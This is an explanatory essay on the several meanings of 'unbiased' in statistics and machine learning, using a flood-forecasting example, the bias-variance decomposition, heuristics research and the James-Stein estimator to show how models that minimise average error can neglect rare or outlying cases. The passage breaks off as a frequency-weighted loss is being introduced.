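# Why an unbiased model is not automatically a good one: accuracy on common patterns and sensitivity to outliers

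## What "unbiased" means, and what counts as an outlier

In statistics and machine learning, bias usually means a consistent departure from some standard. A kitchen scale that reads half a kilogram heavy is biased, and so is a survey that reaches only people who own telephones. "Unbiased" has several exact meanings, and a model can satisfy most of them yet fail on the rare cases people most wanted it for, such as a flood or an unusual disease. People who build or buy predictive models still tend to hear the word as praise, and often as a guarantee of quality.

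A model here is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) illustrate the usual way of making one with a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. The university collects records of past students (the training data) and runs a learning algorithm on them to produce a model it can apply to new students. The algorithm compares predictions using a loss function, a formula that gives each prediction a penalty based on how far it is from the truth. Training adjusts the model until the average penalty over the training data is as small as the algorithm can make it. For quantities, the most common loss function is squared error, which gives a miss of 1 m a penalty of 1 and a miss of 3 m a penalty of 9. Choosing a measure of success involves a judgement about what matters, which is one reason Fazelpour and Danks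 deny that algorithms are neutral.

Suppose a river stands at 1 m on nine days and floods to 11 m on the tenth. Its average level is (9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2 m. If a model has no information about the weather and must give the same forecast every day, the best forecast under squared error is 2 m. This is 1 m too high on nine days and 9 m too low on the tenth, so the average squared error is (9 × 1 + 81) / 10 = 9. A constant forecast of 1 m or 3 m would score 10. A model that learns to forecast 2 m has therefore been trained correctly, even though it never warns people living beside the river of a flood.

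### Five meanings of "unbiased"

Statisticians use the word "unbiased" primarily for estimators, which are rules for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates, averaged over repeated samples, equal the true value. This describes the rule and implies very little about any single estimate. Suppose a river stands at 1 m on ordinary days and 11 m on flood days, and each day has a 1/10 chance of flooding, independently of the others. Its long-run average is then 2 m. An engineer who estimates this by averaging ten daily readings gets 1 + *k* metres if *k* of those days had floods. Over repeated samples, these estimates average exactly 2 m, so the rule is unbiased. Yet about 35% of samples contain no flood (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and give 1 m, about 39% contain one flood and give 2 m, and the remaining 26% give 3 m or more.

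A rule's variance is how much its estimates spread from one sample to the next. A slightly biased rule with much less variance can be more accurate than an unbiased one. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, uses "estimator bias" more loosely, for the gap between one sample and the population, as when a group averages 210 cm in height and the population averages 170 cm. Under the stricter definition, that gap is sampling error unless it persists on average over many samples.

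Forecasts are calibrated if, among all the cases given the same forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a "30% chance of rain". Calibration is a stricter condition than an average error of zero. If a forecaster announces 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 20% equally often on days when it rains 40% of the time, the errors cancel but the forecasts are badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives every day the long-run share of rainy days is calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. They lack discrimination, which is the degree to which a model's outputs separate cases that turn out differently.

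Samples can be unbiased too, in two different senses. The word may mean that the sample is representative, with each kind of case present in the same proportion as in the population, or that the procedure for choosing it was fair. Stinson explains selection bias as a procedure that does not give all members of the population an equal chance of being chosen, and imagines researchers who pin a sign-up sheet so high on the board that they recruit mostly tall people. A biased procedure can still happen to produce a representative sample. Public Discourse (2023), reviewing a book on bias by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, describes a pollster who chooses a city without knowing that it mirrors the whole United States. With rare cases, the worry is instead that even a perfectly fair procedure often misses them, as it did for the engineers whose ten days included no flood.

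Computer scientists also use "bias" in a neutral sense. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning is impossible without it, as Waters and Honenberger (2025) recount in *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review of what "bias" means in AI. Suppose the river records also show the rainfall upstream, which was zero before each of the nine ordinary days and 80 mm before the flood. The level might rise steadily with the rain, or it might stay at 1 m until the rain passes 60 mm and then jump to 11 m. Both rules fit all ten days without error. For a day with 40 mm of rain, however, the steady rule gives 6 m and the threshold rule gives 1 m. A learner cannot choose between the rules from these ten days alone, so without a preference it has no way to make a forecast.

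So a learner that is unbiased in this sense cannot generalise at all. Waters and Honenberger caution that Mitchell's argument shows only that some preference is necessary, not that more preference is better or that any given preference is a good one. One possible rule fits the old data perfectly but gets every new case wrong, and a learner that preferred it would do no better than one that gave no answer.

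Most public argument about biased algorithms concerns how they treat groups of people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, defines algorithmic bias as unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes based on race, gender or other attributes. Fairness can mean that groups receive a given decision equally often, that they suffer each type of error equally often, or that a given score predicts the outcome equally well in each group. Waters and Honenberger note that in many cases no model can meet all of these standards together. Anyone who calls a model fair therefore still has to name the measure.

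### What the meanings have in common

The simplest attempt at a common definition is in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, where Danks and London (2017) define bias as "deviation from a standard". Each standard gives its own type of bias, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their figures for American professions, women are 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares differ from women's share of the population, so both professions show statistical bias. Whether either shows moral bias depends on a separate, moral standard. Danks and London also imagine a self-driving car meant for the whole United States whose developers gathered nearly all their data in Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it has a lot relative to traffic across the country.

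In some of Danks and London's cases, the law forbids a model to use a variable that carries real information about the outcome. The model then deviates from the legal standard if it uses the variable and from the statistical standard if it ignores it. Danks and London conclude that calling a model biased is uninformative unless the speaker names the standard and explains why deviating from it is objectionable. Calling a model unbiased without naming a standard must be just as uninformative.

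Waters and Honenberger object that this definition is too wide. A burglary deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and a sprint too slow to make the team deviates from the standard of the tryout, but nobody would call either one biased. One repair is to count only systematic deviations, as Fazelpour and Danks do in their later paper. This excludes a single burglary or a single slow sprint, but it still counts a career burglar's crimes as biased, because they deviate from the law systematically.

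Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, gives a similar, norm-theoretic account, on which bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". This account also covers some mistakes that are not biases. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", and a review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds people who regularly commit the same fallacy in logic. Both kinds of mistake depart systematically from genuine norms. Kelly's answer is partly that he does not offer necessary and sufficient conditions, as Kishore (2024) also points out in a review of *Bias*. He wants to capture what is theoretically important in the concept, and he accepts some distance from ordinary usage at the margins.

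The other part of Kelly's answer is symmetry. He holds that, in typical cases, a biased person or thing violates a standard that requires treating like cases alike. This also explains harmless uses of the word, as when we call a coin biased because it favours one face. Antony (2022) remarks that nothing is wrong with such a coin until someone bets with it against people who believe it is fair. Waters and Honenberger adopt this idea for AI systems and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard".

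Waters and Honenberger then sort problematic biases into three classes. An error bias is a mismatch between a model and what it represents. An inequality bias is a difference in the treatment of people or data points from different groups. It may be fair, as when a hospital gives more care to patients at higher risk. A process bias is a gap between how a system works and some ideal way of working, such as reasoning by the laws of probability. Their 2024 preprint described these classes as three kinds of broken symmetry. The published version presents them as three reasons why a bias, once found, may be unacceptable.

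If symmetry has to hold between comparable cases, the burglar and the athlete do not count as biased. The burglar may rob every house on the street impartially, and the athlete is simply slow. The same reading helps with a harder example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in which a basketball referee misapplies one rule and calls a foul on the player with the ball whenever a defender steps into his path. He does this to both teams equally often. On the norm-theoretic account he is biased, because he departs from the rules systematically, but the reviewer considers him merely incompetent. Symmetry between the two teams supports the reviewer's verdict. But one could just as well compare attackers with defenders, and then the referee clearly favors the defenders. The verdict therefore depends on which comparison is "contextually relevant", and the definition contains no rule for deciding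 that.

The three classes make this worse, because only inequality bias compares like with like. Error bias and process bias compare a system with its target or with an ideal, and if a mismatch with an ideal counts as a broken symmetry, then so does the burglar's failure to behave like an ideal citizen. Waters and Honenberger partly concede this when they write that "inequality bias" technically fits every case of bias, since inequality is another word for asymmetry. Their account is narrower than Danks and London's only if it is limited to comparisons between like cases, and then it needs a separate explanation of error. For estimators, bias can be explained as an imbalance between overestimates and underestimates, but that explanation doesn't cover every inaccuracy. Waters and Honenberger's objection to Danks and London therefore applies, in a weaker form, to their own definition.

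There is also a dispute about whether bias can ever be innocent. Johnson defends a rival, functional account on which a bias is whatever leads a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits many. The human visual system, for instance, assumes that light comes from above, and it could not read depth from shading without some such assumption. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many typical cases of bias are not best understood this way. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense. Statisticians and computer scientists don't need to settle this dispute, since they define "biased estimator" and "inductive bias" by stipulation. The rivals also agree on the practical point. Waters and Honenberger, like Danks and London, want anyone who alleges bias to specify the standard and explain whether departing from it is bad.

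### The river, standard by standard

The model that always predicts 2 m has an average error of zero. It is also calibrated, because the average level on the days when it predicts 2 m is 2 m. Its training sample was representative, with one flood in ten days. If the 2 m came from averaging the readings, it also came from an unbiased estimator.

The model has an inductive bias, because someone restricted it to a single constant and so preferred that to every rule that uses rain. Whether it treats all days equally depends on what we compare. It gives every day the same forecast, but that forecast is off by 1 m on ordinary days and by 9 m on the flood day. Waters and Honenberger list uneven accuracy across different parts of the world among their asymmetries, so by that standard the model is biased, even though its errors sum to zero.

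Its usefulness is easier to judge beside some alternatives. Suppose the town sounds the alarm whenever the forecast exceeds 5 m.

| Forecast over the ten days | Average error | Calibrated | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m every day | 0 | yes | none; misses the flood |
| 1 m on eight days; 6 m on two days, one of them the flood | 0 | yes | catches the flood, with one false alarm |
| 1 m on ordinary days; 11 m on the flood day | 0 | yes | catches the flood |
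| 2 m on ordinary days; 12 m on the flood day | 1 m too high | no | catches the flood |

Three of these forecasters are equally unbiased and calibrated, yet they range from useless to perfect. The forecaster that reads 1 m too high every day is biased, but the town would be much safer with it than with the constant forecast of 2 m. Its hit rate, the share of real floods it detects, is 100%, compared with zero for the constant forecast.

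### Four things people call outliers

An outlier is a data point far from the rest. Points can be outliers for very different reasons, because the definition concerns only their position.

Some outliers are measurement errors, such as a water level recorded as 110 m because a clerk misplaced a decimal point. The water never reached that level, so the right response is to correct the entry or discard it.

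The 11 m flood is a rare but valid case. It lies just as clearly apart from the nine ordinary days, but deleting it would make the record less true. Algorithms can neglect such cases even when nobody has decided that they should. Stinson takes an example from Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) about k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into *k* clusters by keeping the total distance between the points and their cluster centres small. Suppose the data contain one large, spread-out group and one small group at a distance. When told to find two clusters, k-means places both centres inside the large group and in effect treats the small group as outliers. The small group's data are valid, but it has too few points to have much effect on the total distance. Ghadiri and colleagues altered the objective slightly and got one cluster for each group.

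An extreme value of a familiar quantity is a different case. If heavy rain raises the river to 14 m, higher than any level on record, the cause is familiar, but a model has to extend its rule beyond the range of its training data. An event can also be rare without being extreme. If ice jams the channel during a dry week and the water rises to 4 m, that is very unusual even though the water level is ordinary.

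Finally, some outliers are cases of a new kind. If a dam upstream breaks in dry weather, the water may reach 11 m, which the gauge has shown before, but the link between rain and water level that the model relied on no longer holds. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car built for American roads and then used in the United Kingdom, where the lanes, junctions and other cars are familiar but traffic keeps to the other side.

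A single reading rarely shows whether an outlier is an error or a real extreme. A gauge that reports 14 m may be broken, or it may be recording the worst flood in a century. Someone has to check a second gauge or look at the river to find out. For the same reason, a procedure that protects a model from bad data by discounting distant points is liable to discount real floods along with typing errors.

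### The argument in premises

The case against treating "unbiased" as a certificate of quality is short enough to set out in full.

"Unbiased" means that a model meets one particular standard, such as zero average error, calibration or equal error rates between groups.

Whether a model is useful or safe for a purpose depends on several standards, often including how it handles rare, extreme or new cases.

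Premise 3: A model can meet the one standard and fail the others.

Conclusion: That a model is unbiased does not settle whether it is useful or safe.

Danks and London's analysis supports the first premise, and the river example establishes the third. The second is hard to deny in general, but what it means in practice depends on the purpose. For a waterworks that needs only the river's average level over the year, the figure of 2 m is enough.

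The constant forecast of 2 m passes as unbiased because the test is weak, requiring only that the average error over all days be zero. A stricter test requires zero average error separately on dry days and on days after heavy rain. The constant forecast fails this test, since the river stands at 11 m after 80 mm of rain. Stricter standards of unbiasedness do come closer to usefulness, but only as far as the model's inputs allow. Without rainfall data, a model has the same inputs every day, so 2 m is the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. The forecast then has no bias left to remove, and the town needs a rain gauge to improve it.

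A forecaster can be both unbiased and sensitive to floods, like the one that predicts 1 m on ordinary days and 11 m on the flood day. Whether a real model can be both depends on its inputs, how many floods its training data contain, and how heavily its loss function penalises missed floods.

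## Why a biased estimate can be more accurate, and whom the bias harms

The engineers who averaged ten readings of the river used an unbiased rule, but their estimate was still a metre off when the sample contained no flood. A rule can be off on average, or its estimates can vary from sample to sample. Statisticians separate these two problems by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into parts.

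### Bias, variance and noise

Let *m* be the conditional mean for a given set of inputs. A new outcome is *y* = *m* + *e*, where the noise *e* averages zero and has nothing to do with the training data. Let *g* be the prediction a learner makes after training on one sample, and *ḡ* the average of its predictions over all the samples it might have drawn. The error then splits like this:

*y* − *g* = (*m* − *ḡ*) + (*ḡ* − *g*) + *e*

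Squaring the right-hand side produces three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average zero, because *m* − *ḡ* is a fixed number, the other two pieces each average zero, and the noise in a new outcome is independent of the sample that produced *g*. Only the squares remain:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The bias is *ḡ* − *m*, the variance is the average of (*g* − *ḡ*)², and the noise is the average of *e*². A learner with these inputs cannot reduce the noise, but it can accept some bias in exchange for less variance. A small bias adds little to the expected squared error because it enters as a square.

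The constant forecast of 2 m had an average squared error of 9, which is also the variance of the daily river level, so the average of ten independent readings has a variance of 0.9. Suppose the engineers also know that a similar river nearby averages 3 m, and they report the midpoint between their own average and 3 m. Pulling an estimate towards a common value in this way is called shrinkage. Their reports now average 2.5 m, half a metre too high, but halving the weight on the readings cuts the variance to a quarter.

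| Rule | Squared bias | Variance | Error in estimating the average | Error in predicting a new day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten readings | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Midpoint between that average and 3 m | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.475 | 9.475 |

The biased rule nearly halves the error in the estimate. It remains more accurate as long as the borrowed figure is within about 1.6 m of the true average. The engineers cannot check this, because the true average is what they are trying to find. The advantage also disappears with more data. After a hundred readings, the unbiased average has an error of 0.09, while the midpoint rule has an error of about 0.27, of which 0.25 is its squared bias.

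The sum of three terms applies only to squared error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that bias and variance multiply instead if every mistake counts the same, however large. The town's flood alarm works this way. If the forecast is 9 m and the river reaches 11 m, the forecast is 2 m too low but still sets off an alarm set for 5 m, so the bias does not harm the people by the river.

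### Why a learner needs some preference

Mitchell's argument that learning requires inductive bias is based on counting the possible rules. If the town records three yes-or-no facts about each day (whether it rained heavily upstream, whether snow was melting, and whether the ground was already wet), there are 2³ = 8 kinds of day and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds bring a flood. Error-free records of six of the eight kinds would rule out all but four rules. Those four give every possible combination of answers for the other two kinds, so for each unseen kind, two rules predict a flood and two predict none. More records of the same six kinds would not break the tie.

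Preferring rules that use a single fact would break the tie. If floods came on every recorded day with heavy rain and on no other recorded day, that preference leads to the rain rule, which gives a prediction for all eight kinds of day.

Inductive bias is different from the bias in the decomposition, though the two are easily confused. A learner restricted to single-fact rules has a strong inductive bias, but if rain alone causes the floods, its predictions need not be off on average. It also has less variance than a learner that can use all 256 rules, because it has fewer wrong rules to choose from when the sample is unlucky. But if a flood requires both heavy rain and wet ground, the restricted learner can never find the right rule, however much data it gets.

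### Simple rules and scarce data

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use this trade-off between bias and variance to defend human rules of thumb. Their main example uses London's mean daily temperatures for the year 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials to them. A polynomial is a curve built from powers of the date, and its degree is the highest power it uses. Higher-degree curves fitted the sampled days more closely, but the error in predicting the other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose. A degree-12 curve has 13 adjustable numbers, enough to follow wiggles in the sample that aren't part of the seasonal pattern.

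Nobody knows London's true seasonal curve, so the bias of each polynomial can't be measured. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a town whose temperature follows a known curve of degree 3. A later chapter by Brighton and Gigerenzer, *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, specifies 30 readings per sample and random measurement error with variance 4. Curves of degree 1 and 2 are biased because they cannot match the true shape, however many readings are used to fit them. Curves of degree 3 or more are unbiased. Degree 3 predicted best, as expected, but the biased curve of degree 2 predicted better than the unbiased curve of degree 10.

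Their other evidence concerns a rule called take-the-best, which guesses which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks cues one at a time, starting with the one that has been right most often (whether the city has a major-league football team, say). It stops at the first cue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest. Over 20 data sets it used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, the standard method of weighting all the cues. Regression fitted the known cases better but predicted new ones worse. In further tests take-the-best also beat several machine-learning methods, including two that build decision trees.

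Gigerenzer and Brighton's analysis suggests that take-the-best wins because of its low variance, not its bias, despite their paper's subtitle, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*. They compared take-the-best with a more elaborate version that allows for overlap between cues, in two artificial environments where they could measure bias and variance separately. The simple version was more accurate in one environment and less accurate in the other. Variance decided both results, and bias had almost no part in either. Take-the-best even lost in the second environment when it had no bias there. So the polynomials show that a biased estimator can be more accurate, while take-the-best shows that a strong inductive bias can improve accuracy by reducing variance.

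Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, compares two methods of finding a burglar's home from the locations of the crimes. The burglar committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County while living at one address. One method takes the centre of the crime locations. The other estimates a probability for every part of the map, based on the finding that burglars offend less often farther from home. With all 15 locations, the probability map was almost exactly right and the centre was about 1.5 km out. With fewer than nine, the centre did better, because it moved much less from one subset of crimes to another. This example covers only one burglar, and Brighton says he chose his examples to make a point about variance. He also reports a larger comparison from retailing, in which managers' rules such as "a customer who has bought nothing for nine months has left" classified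 clothing customers with 83% accuracy, against 75% for a detailed probability model. For airline customers the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers the two methods tied.

The most serious objection comes from Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights on the cues so as to minimise

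(squared error on the training data) + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights)

With *θ* = 0 this is ordinary regression. Raising *θ* pulls all the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to starting with a stronger prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner knows in which direction each cue points. Then, as the strength of the prior grows without limit, the weights all become tiny and equal. Only their relative size affects which option wins, so the model ends up counting the cues favouring each option, a known rule of thumb called tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses the overlap between cues, turns into take-the-best in the same way.

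So the simple rules sit at one end of a scale and ordinary regression at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested the range in between on the same 20 data sets, and an intermediate prior predicted best in every one. On this account, simple rules do well because a very strong prior happens to be closer to the truth than no prior, although a moderate prior is closer than either.

Brighton's paper suggests a reply. A prior is optimal only relative to a probability model of the world, and nobody has a model of burglars or bank failures that deserves such trust. He thinks it is more sensible to compare methods by how well they predict and to stop talking about optimality. That is fair, but it does not overturn the result on the 20 data sets, which came from real cities and house prices and did not depend on anyone knowing the right prior. A more practical difficulty is that Parpart and colleagues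 could see accuracy across the whole range of priors, whereas a forecaster with 20 cases has to pick one in advance, and picking it from so few cases adds back some variance. Neither point favors the unbiased method, because the moderate priors that won are biased too, and ordinary regression was less accurate than they were on every data set.

### What very large models changed

As a large neural network grows, its error on new cases often falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where it can just fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes well below the earlier low point. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. It does not fit the lesson textbooks used to draw from curves like London's, which was that bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, so the best size lies somewhere in the middle.

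The decomposition survives this, since it is only algebra. What fails is the assumption that a larger model must have more variance. Linear regression already shows why. Take *n* training cases and *p* inputs, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let the noise in the outcomes also have variance 1. Once *p* exceeds *n*, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the learner takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. The noise then adds this much variance to its predictions:

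*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1) when *p* < *n* − 1, and *n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) when *p* > *n* + 1

With 30 training cases, 10 inputs give a variance of about 0.5 and 25 inputs give 6.25. Near 30 inputs the variance grows without limit, because only one set of weights fits the data and matching the noise requires large weights. With 60 inputs the variance falls back to about 1, and with 300 it is 0.1, because the learner can spread the same noise over many small weights. But the preference for small weights shrinks real effects along with the noise, so in this setting the bias grows unless the additional inputs help describe the true relationship.

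Networks also seem to favour some rules over others, though nobody deliberately designed them to. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained successful image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks memorised the labels, so their design did not rule out useless rules. Yet they generalised well when trained on the real labels. One proposed explanation is that a network with randomly chosen parameters is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Another is that training finds simple patterns first, partly because many examples share them, which also affects how networks learn patterns that few examples share. Neither explanation is complete, but both fit Mitchell's argument. A learner that is able to learn any rule can still generalise, provided it favours some rules over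 others.

### Stein's result

In London, and in the retail and burglary cases, the biased method was more accurate because of the particular circumstances, and it might have been less accurate elsewhere. Charles Stein found a setting in which a biased method is more accurate on average whatever the true values are.

Suppose someone measures *N* quantities once each. Each measurement *zᵢ* scatters around its own true mean *μᵢ* in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, independently of the others. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. That estimate is unbiased and has an expected squared error of 1, so the expected total is *N*. Stein proved in the 1950s that with three or more means one can always do better, and in 1961 he and his student Willard James gave an explicit formula:

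estimate of *μᵢ* = (1 − (*N* − 2)/*S*) × *zᵢ*

Here *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten measurements, the formula multiplies each one by 0.6 if *S* = 20 and by 0.9 if *S* = 80. According to the theorem, for *N* ≥ 3 the expected total squared error of these estimates is below *N* for every possible set of true means.

Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a short proof. For any estimate *tᵢ* of *μᵢ*, ordinary algebra gives

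(*tᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² = (*zᵢ* − *tᵢ*)² − (*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² + 2(*tᵢ* − *μᵢ*)(*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)

Now add this up over all the means and take the average over repeated measurements. The middle term contributes −*N*. The last term is twice the sum of the covariances between each estimate and its measurement, and for normal measurements integration by parts turns each covariance into something simpler: the average rate at which *tᵢ* changes when *zᵢ* changes. For the James–Stein formula those rates add up to *N* − (*N* − 2)²/*S*, and the first term adds up to (*N* − 2)²/*S*. Putting the pieces together,

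expected total squared error = *N* − the average of (*N* − 2)²/*S*

The quantity subtracted is positive whenever *N* is at least 3. With two means, it is zero, so the formula leaves the measurements unchanged and does not make them more accurate.

Shrinking the measurements toward zero helps because noise makes them spread out more than the true means. On average, *S* exceeds the sum of the squared true means by *N*. Efron's chapter puts the same idea in Bayesian terms. If the true means themselves came from a normal distribution around zero with variance *A*, the best estimate of each would be (1 − 1/(*A* + 1)) × *zᵢ*. Nobody knows *A*, but with several measurements one can estimate 1/(*A* + 1), and (*N* − 2)/*S* is an unbiased estimate of it. The James–Stein estimator, though biased, uses this unbiased estimate to set the amount of shrinkage. With ten means and *A* = 1, the expected total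 error is 10 for the raw measurements, 5 for someone who knows *A*, and 6 for James–Stein.

The theorem does not require the quantities to be related. One could estimate a river level, a wheat price and a patient's blood pressure together, each in units of its own measurement error, and the total expected error would still fall. The guarantee covers only the total, so someone who cares only about the blood pressure is not assured a better estimate. This limit makes the result less absurd than many people found it.

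### The mean far from the others

The decomposition shows which means the bias harms. Suppose for simplicity that the multiplier is fixed at 0.8. This reduces the variance of every estimate from 1 to 0.8² = 0.64, but it adds a squared bias of (0.2 × *μ*)², which grows as the true mean *μ* moves away from zero. The expected squared error is therefore lower than the raw measurement's for means within 3 of zero and higher for means further away. At *μ* = 4 it is 1.28, compared with 1 for the raw measurement.

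Efron's chapter reports a simulation with the actual formula. Nine of the ten true means lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Here are the average squared errors over a thousand runs for some of them:

| True mean | Raw measurement | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| −0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4.00 | 1.08 | 2.04 |
| Total for all ten | 10.12 | 8.13 |

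The estimates of all nine clustered means improved, and their total error fell by 2.95. The error for the outlying mean rose by 0.96, almost doubling. A fixed multiplier would have done better on the outlying mean, because the formula calculates its multiplier from the same measurements. When chance makes the tenth measurement low, *S* also falls, so the formula shrinks the estimate more when it is already too small. A tenth measurement of 3 typically shrinks to about 2.1.

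The biased estimator is behaving as the theorem requires, and it is better when judged by total squared error. But the unbiased measurement is better if the tenth mean is the one that matters, because it represents the river that floods or the patient with the unusual disease.

### Eighteen baseball players

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) contains the best-known test of Stein's method on real data. Statisticians had been slow to adopt the method, and John Tukey had told a meeting in 1972 that it would save no more than ten per cent in practice. Efron and Morris used the batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) of 18 major-league players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season.

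For this they used a version of the formula that shrinks towards the group's own average, which was .265, and that needs at least four means:

estimate = group average + (1 − (*N* − 3)*σ*²/*S*) × (player's average − group average)

Here *σ*² is the sampling variance of an average over 45 tries, and *S* is now the sum of squared distances from the group average. The 18 raw averages ran from .156 to .400. After shrinkage they ran only from .242 to .294, which amounts to treating most of the early differences between players as luck, and this was largely correct. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives the total squared error as .077 for the raw averages and .022 for the shrunk ones. With less rounding, the ratio of the shrunk error to the raw error is 0.28, so shrinkage removed nearly three quarters of the error.

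The player at the top of the list was Roberto Clemente, whom writers often use to show how shrinkage harms exceptional individuals. According to Albert, Efron and Morris wanted an extreme performer, so they picked Clemente and then looked for other players with exactly 45 tries. They expected him to count against Stein's method. Efron's chapter describes him as an extraordinarily good hitter who "shouldn't have been shrunk so drastically" towards less talented players.

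Clemente's numbers give this complaint little support. His raw average was .400, his shrunk estimate was .294, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. The raw figure was therefore .054 too high and the shrunk one .052 too low. The 1975 paper first transforms the averages so that they all have about the same variance, and its estimate of .290 is .056 too low. Shrinkage is thus slightly better for him on one calculation and slightly worse on the other, but the difference is only .002 each time. That is too small to matter, because the .346 itself rests on only 367 tries and could easily be off by .025. There may be a good case that Clemente deserved a higher estimate, but it rests on his record in other seasons. The simulation is much cleaner evidence of harm to an outlier, because the true means are known exactly.

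Efron and Morris also analysed a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities of El Salvador. The survey tested far more people in some cities than in others, and their method shrinks an estimate more when there is less data behind it. The city with the highest raw figure had an infection rate 29% above what its age structure would predict, but so few people were tested that the margin of error was just as large. Shrinkage cut this excess to under 4%. The next city, at 21%, had a much larger sample, so its figure fell only to 19% and it moved to the top. This adjustment is usually sensible, because most extreme figures come from small samples. But it can also harm a city that has a small sample and a real outbreak, because the method shrinks that city's figure as much as it would shrink a chance result.

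### Limiting the shrinkage

A limited translation estimator keeps most of the gain while limiting the harm to any one player. It follows the James–Stein estimate but stays within a set distance of the raw figure. Efron's chapter sets the limit at one standard deviation of the raw average, which is .066 for these players. Clemente's estimate is then .400 − .066 = .334, and the method loses about a tenth of its advantage overall.

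Efron and Morris calculated the worst case for such limits. The full James–Stein estimate of a single component can have an expected squared error up to 4.60 times that of the raw measurement if the component's true mean lies at the worst possible distance from the others. A limit of about 0.68 standard deviations lowers this maximum to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the savings, which seems a good trade for protecting outliers.

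Yet the limits made the estimate worse for one of the 18 players. Thurman Munson began the season at .178, near the bottom of the list, and then hit .316, better than anyone except Clemente. The table gives the 1975 paper's estimates for three players. The looser limit is designed to keep 90% of the reduction in error, and the tighter one 80%.

| Player | First 45 tries | Full shrinkage | Looser limit | Tighter limit | Rest of season |
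|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .351 | .346 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .254 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .218 | .316 |

With the tighter limit, the estimate for Clemente was almost exactly right. Munson's estimate stayed close to his misleading start, and its error, in units of roughly one standard deviation, rose from 1.08 under full shrinkage to 1.49, the largest for any player. The limit was designed to reduce the worst expected error, but here it increased the worst actual error. This can happen because the figure of 1.52 is an average over all the seasons that a player with a given true ability might have, and Munson had one season, with an unlucky start.

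The limit takes effect only when a raw figure lies far from the group, and it keeps the estimate closer to that figure. This helps a player whose extreme early results reflect his true ability, but it hurts one like Munson, whose extreme early results were misleading. George Scott's case is in some ways more troubling. He went on to hit .303, third best of the 18, but his early average of .222 was too close to the group for the limit to affect his estimate. Limited translation can't protect an exceptional player who looks ordinary in a small sample.

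Better protection has to come from other information. Efron's chapter raises the question "Which others?" about every such method, meaning which other cases an estimate should borrow from, and illustrates it with the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers. Function declines with age, so it makes more sense to pull each volunteer's score towards the typical score for that age than towards the overall average. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, the regression line predicts −1.46 for that age, and the James–Stein formula, applied around the line, gives about −0.45. For Clemente, the obvious source was his own earlier seasons, which would have put his estimate well above .290. Munson was in his first full season and had hardly any earlier record to use.

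## How training for average accuracy treats rare cases

In Efron's simulation, the James–Stein formula lowered the total error while nearly doubling the error for the one outlying mean. Ordinary training can have the same effect without deliberate shrinkage, because it minimises a loss averaged over all the training data.

### A loss weighted by frequency

Sort the training data into kinds of case. If kind *g* makes up a share *p_g* of the data and the model's average loss on it is *L_g*, then

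average loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

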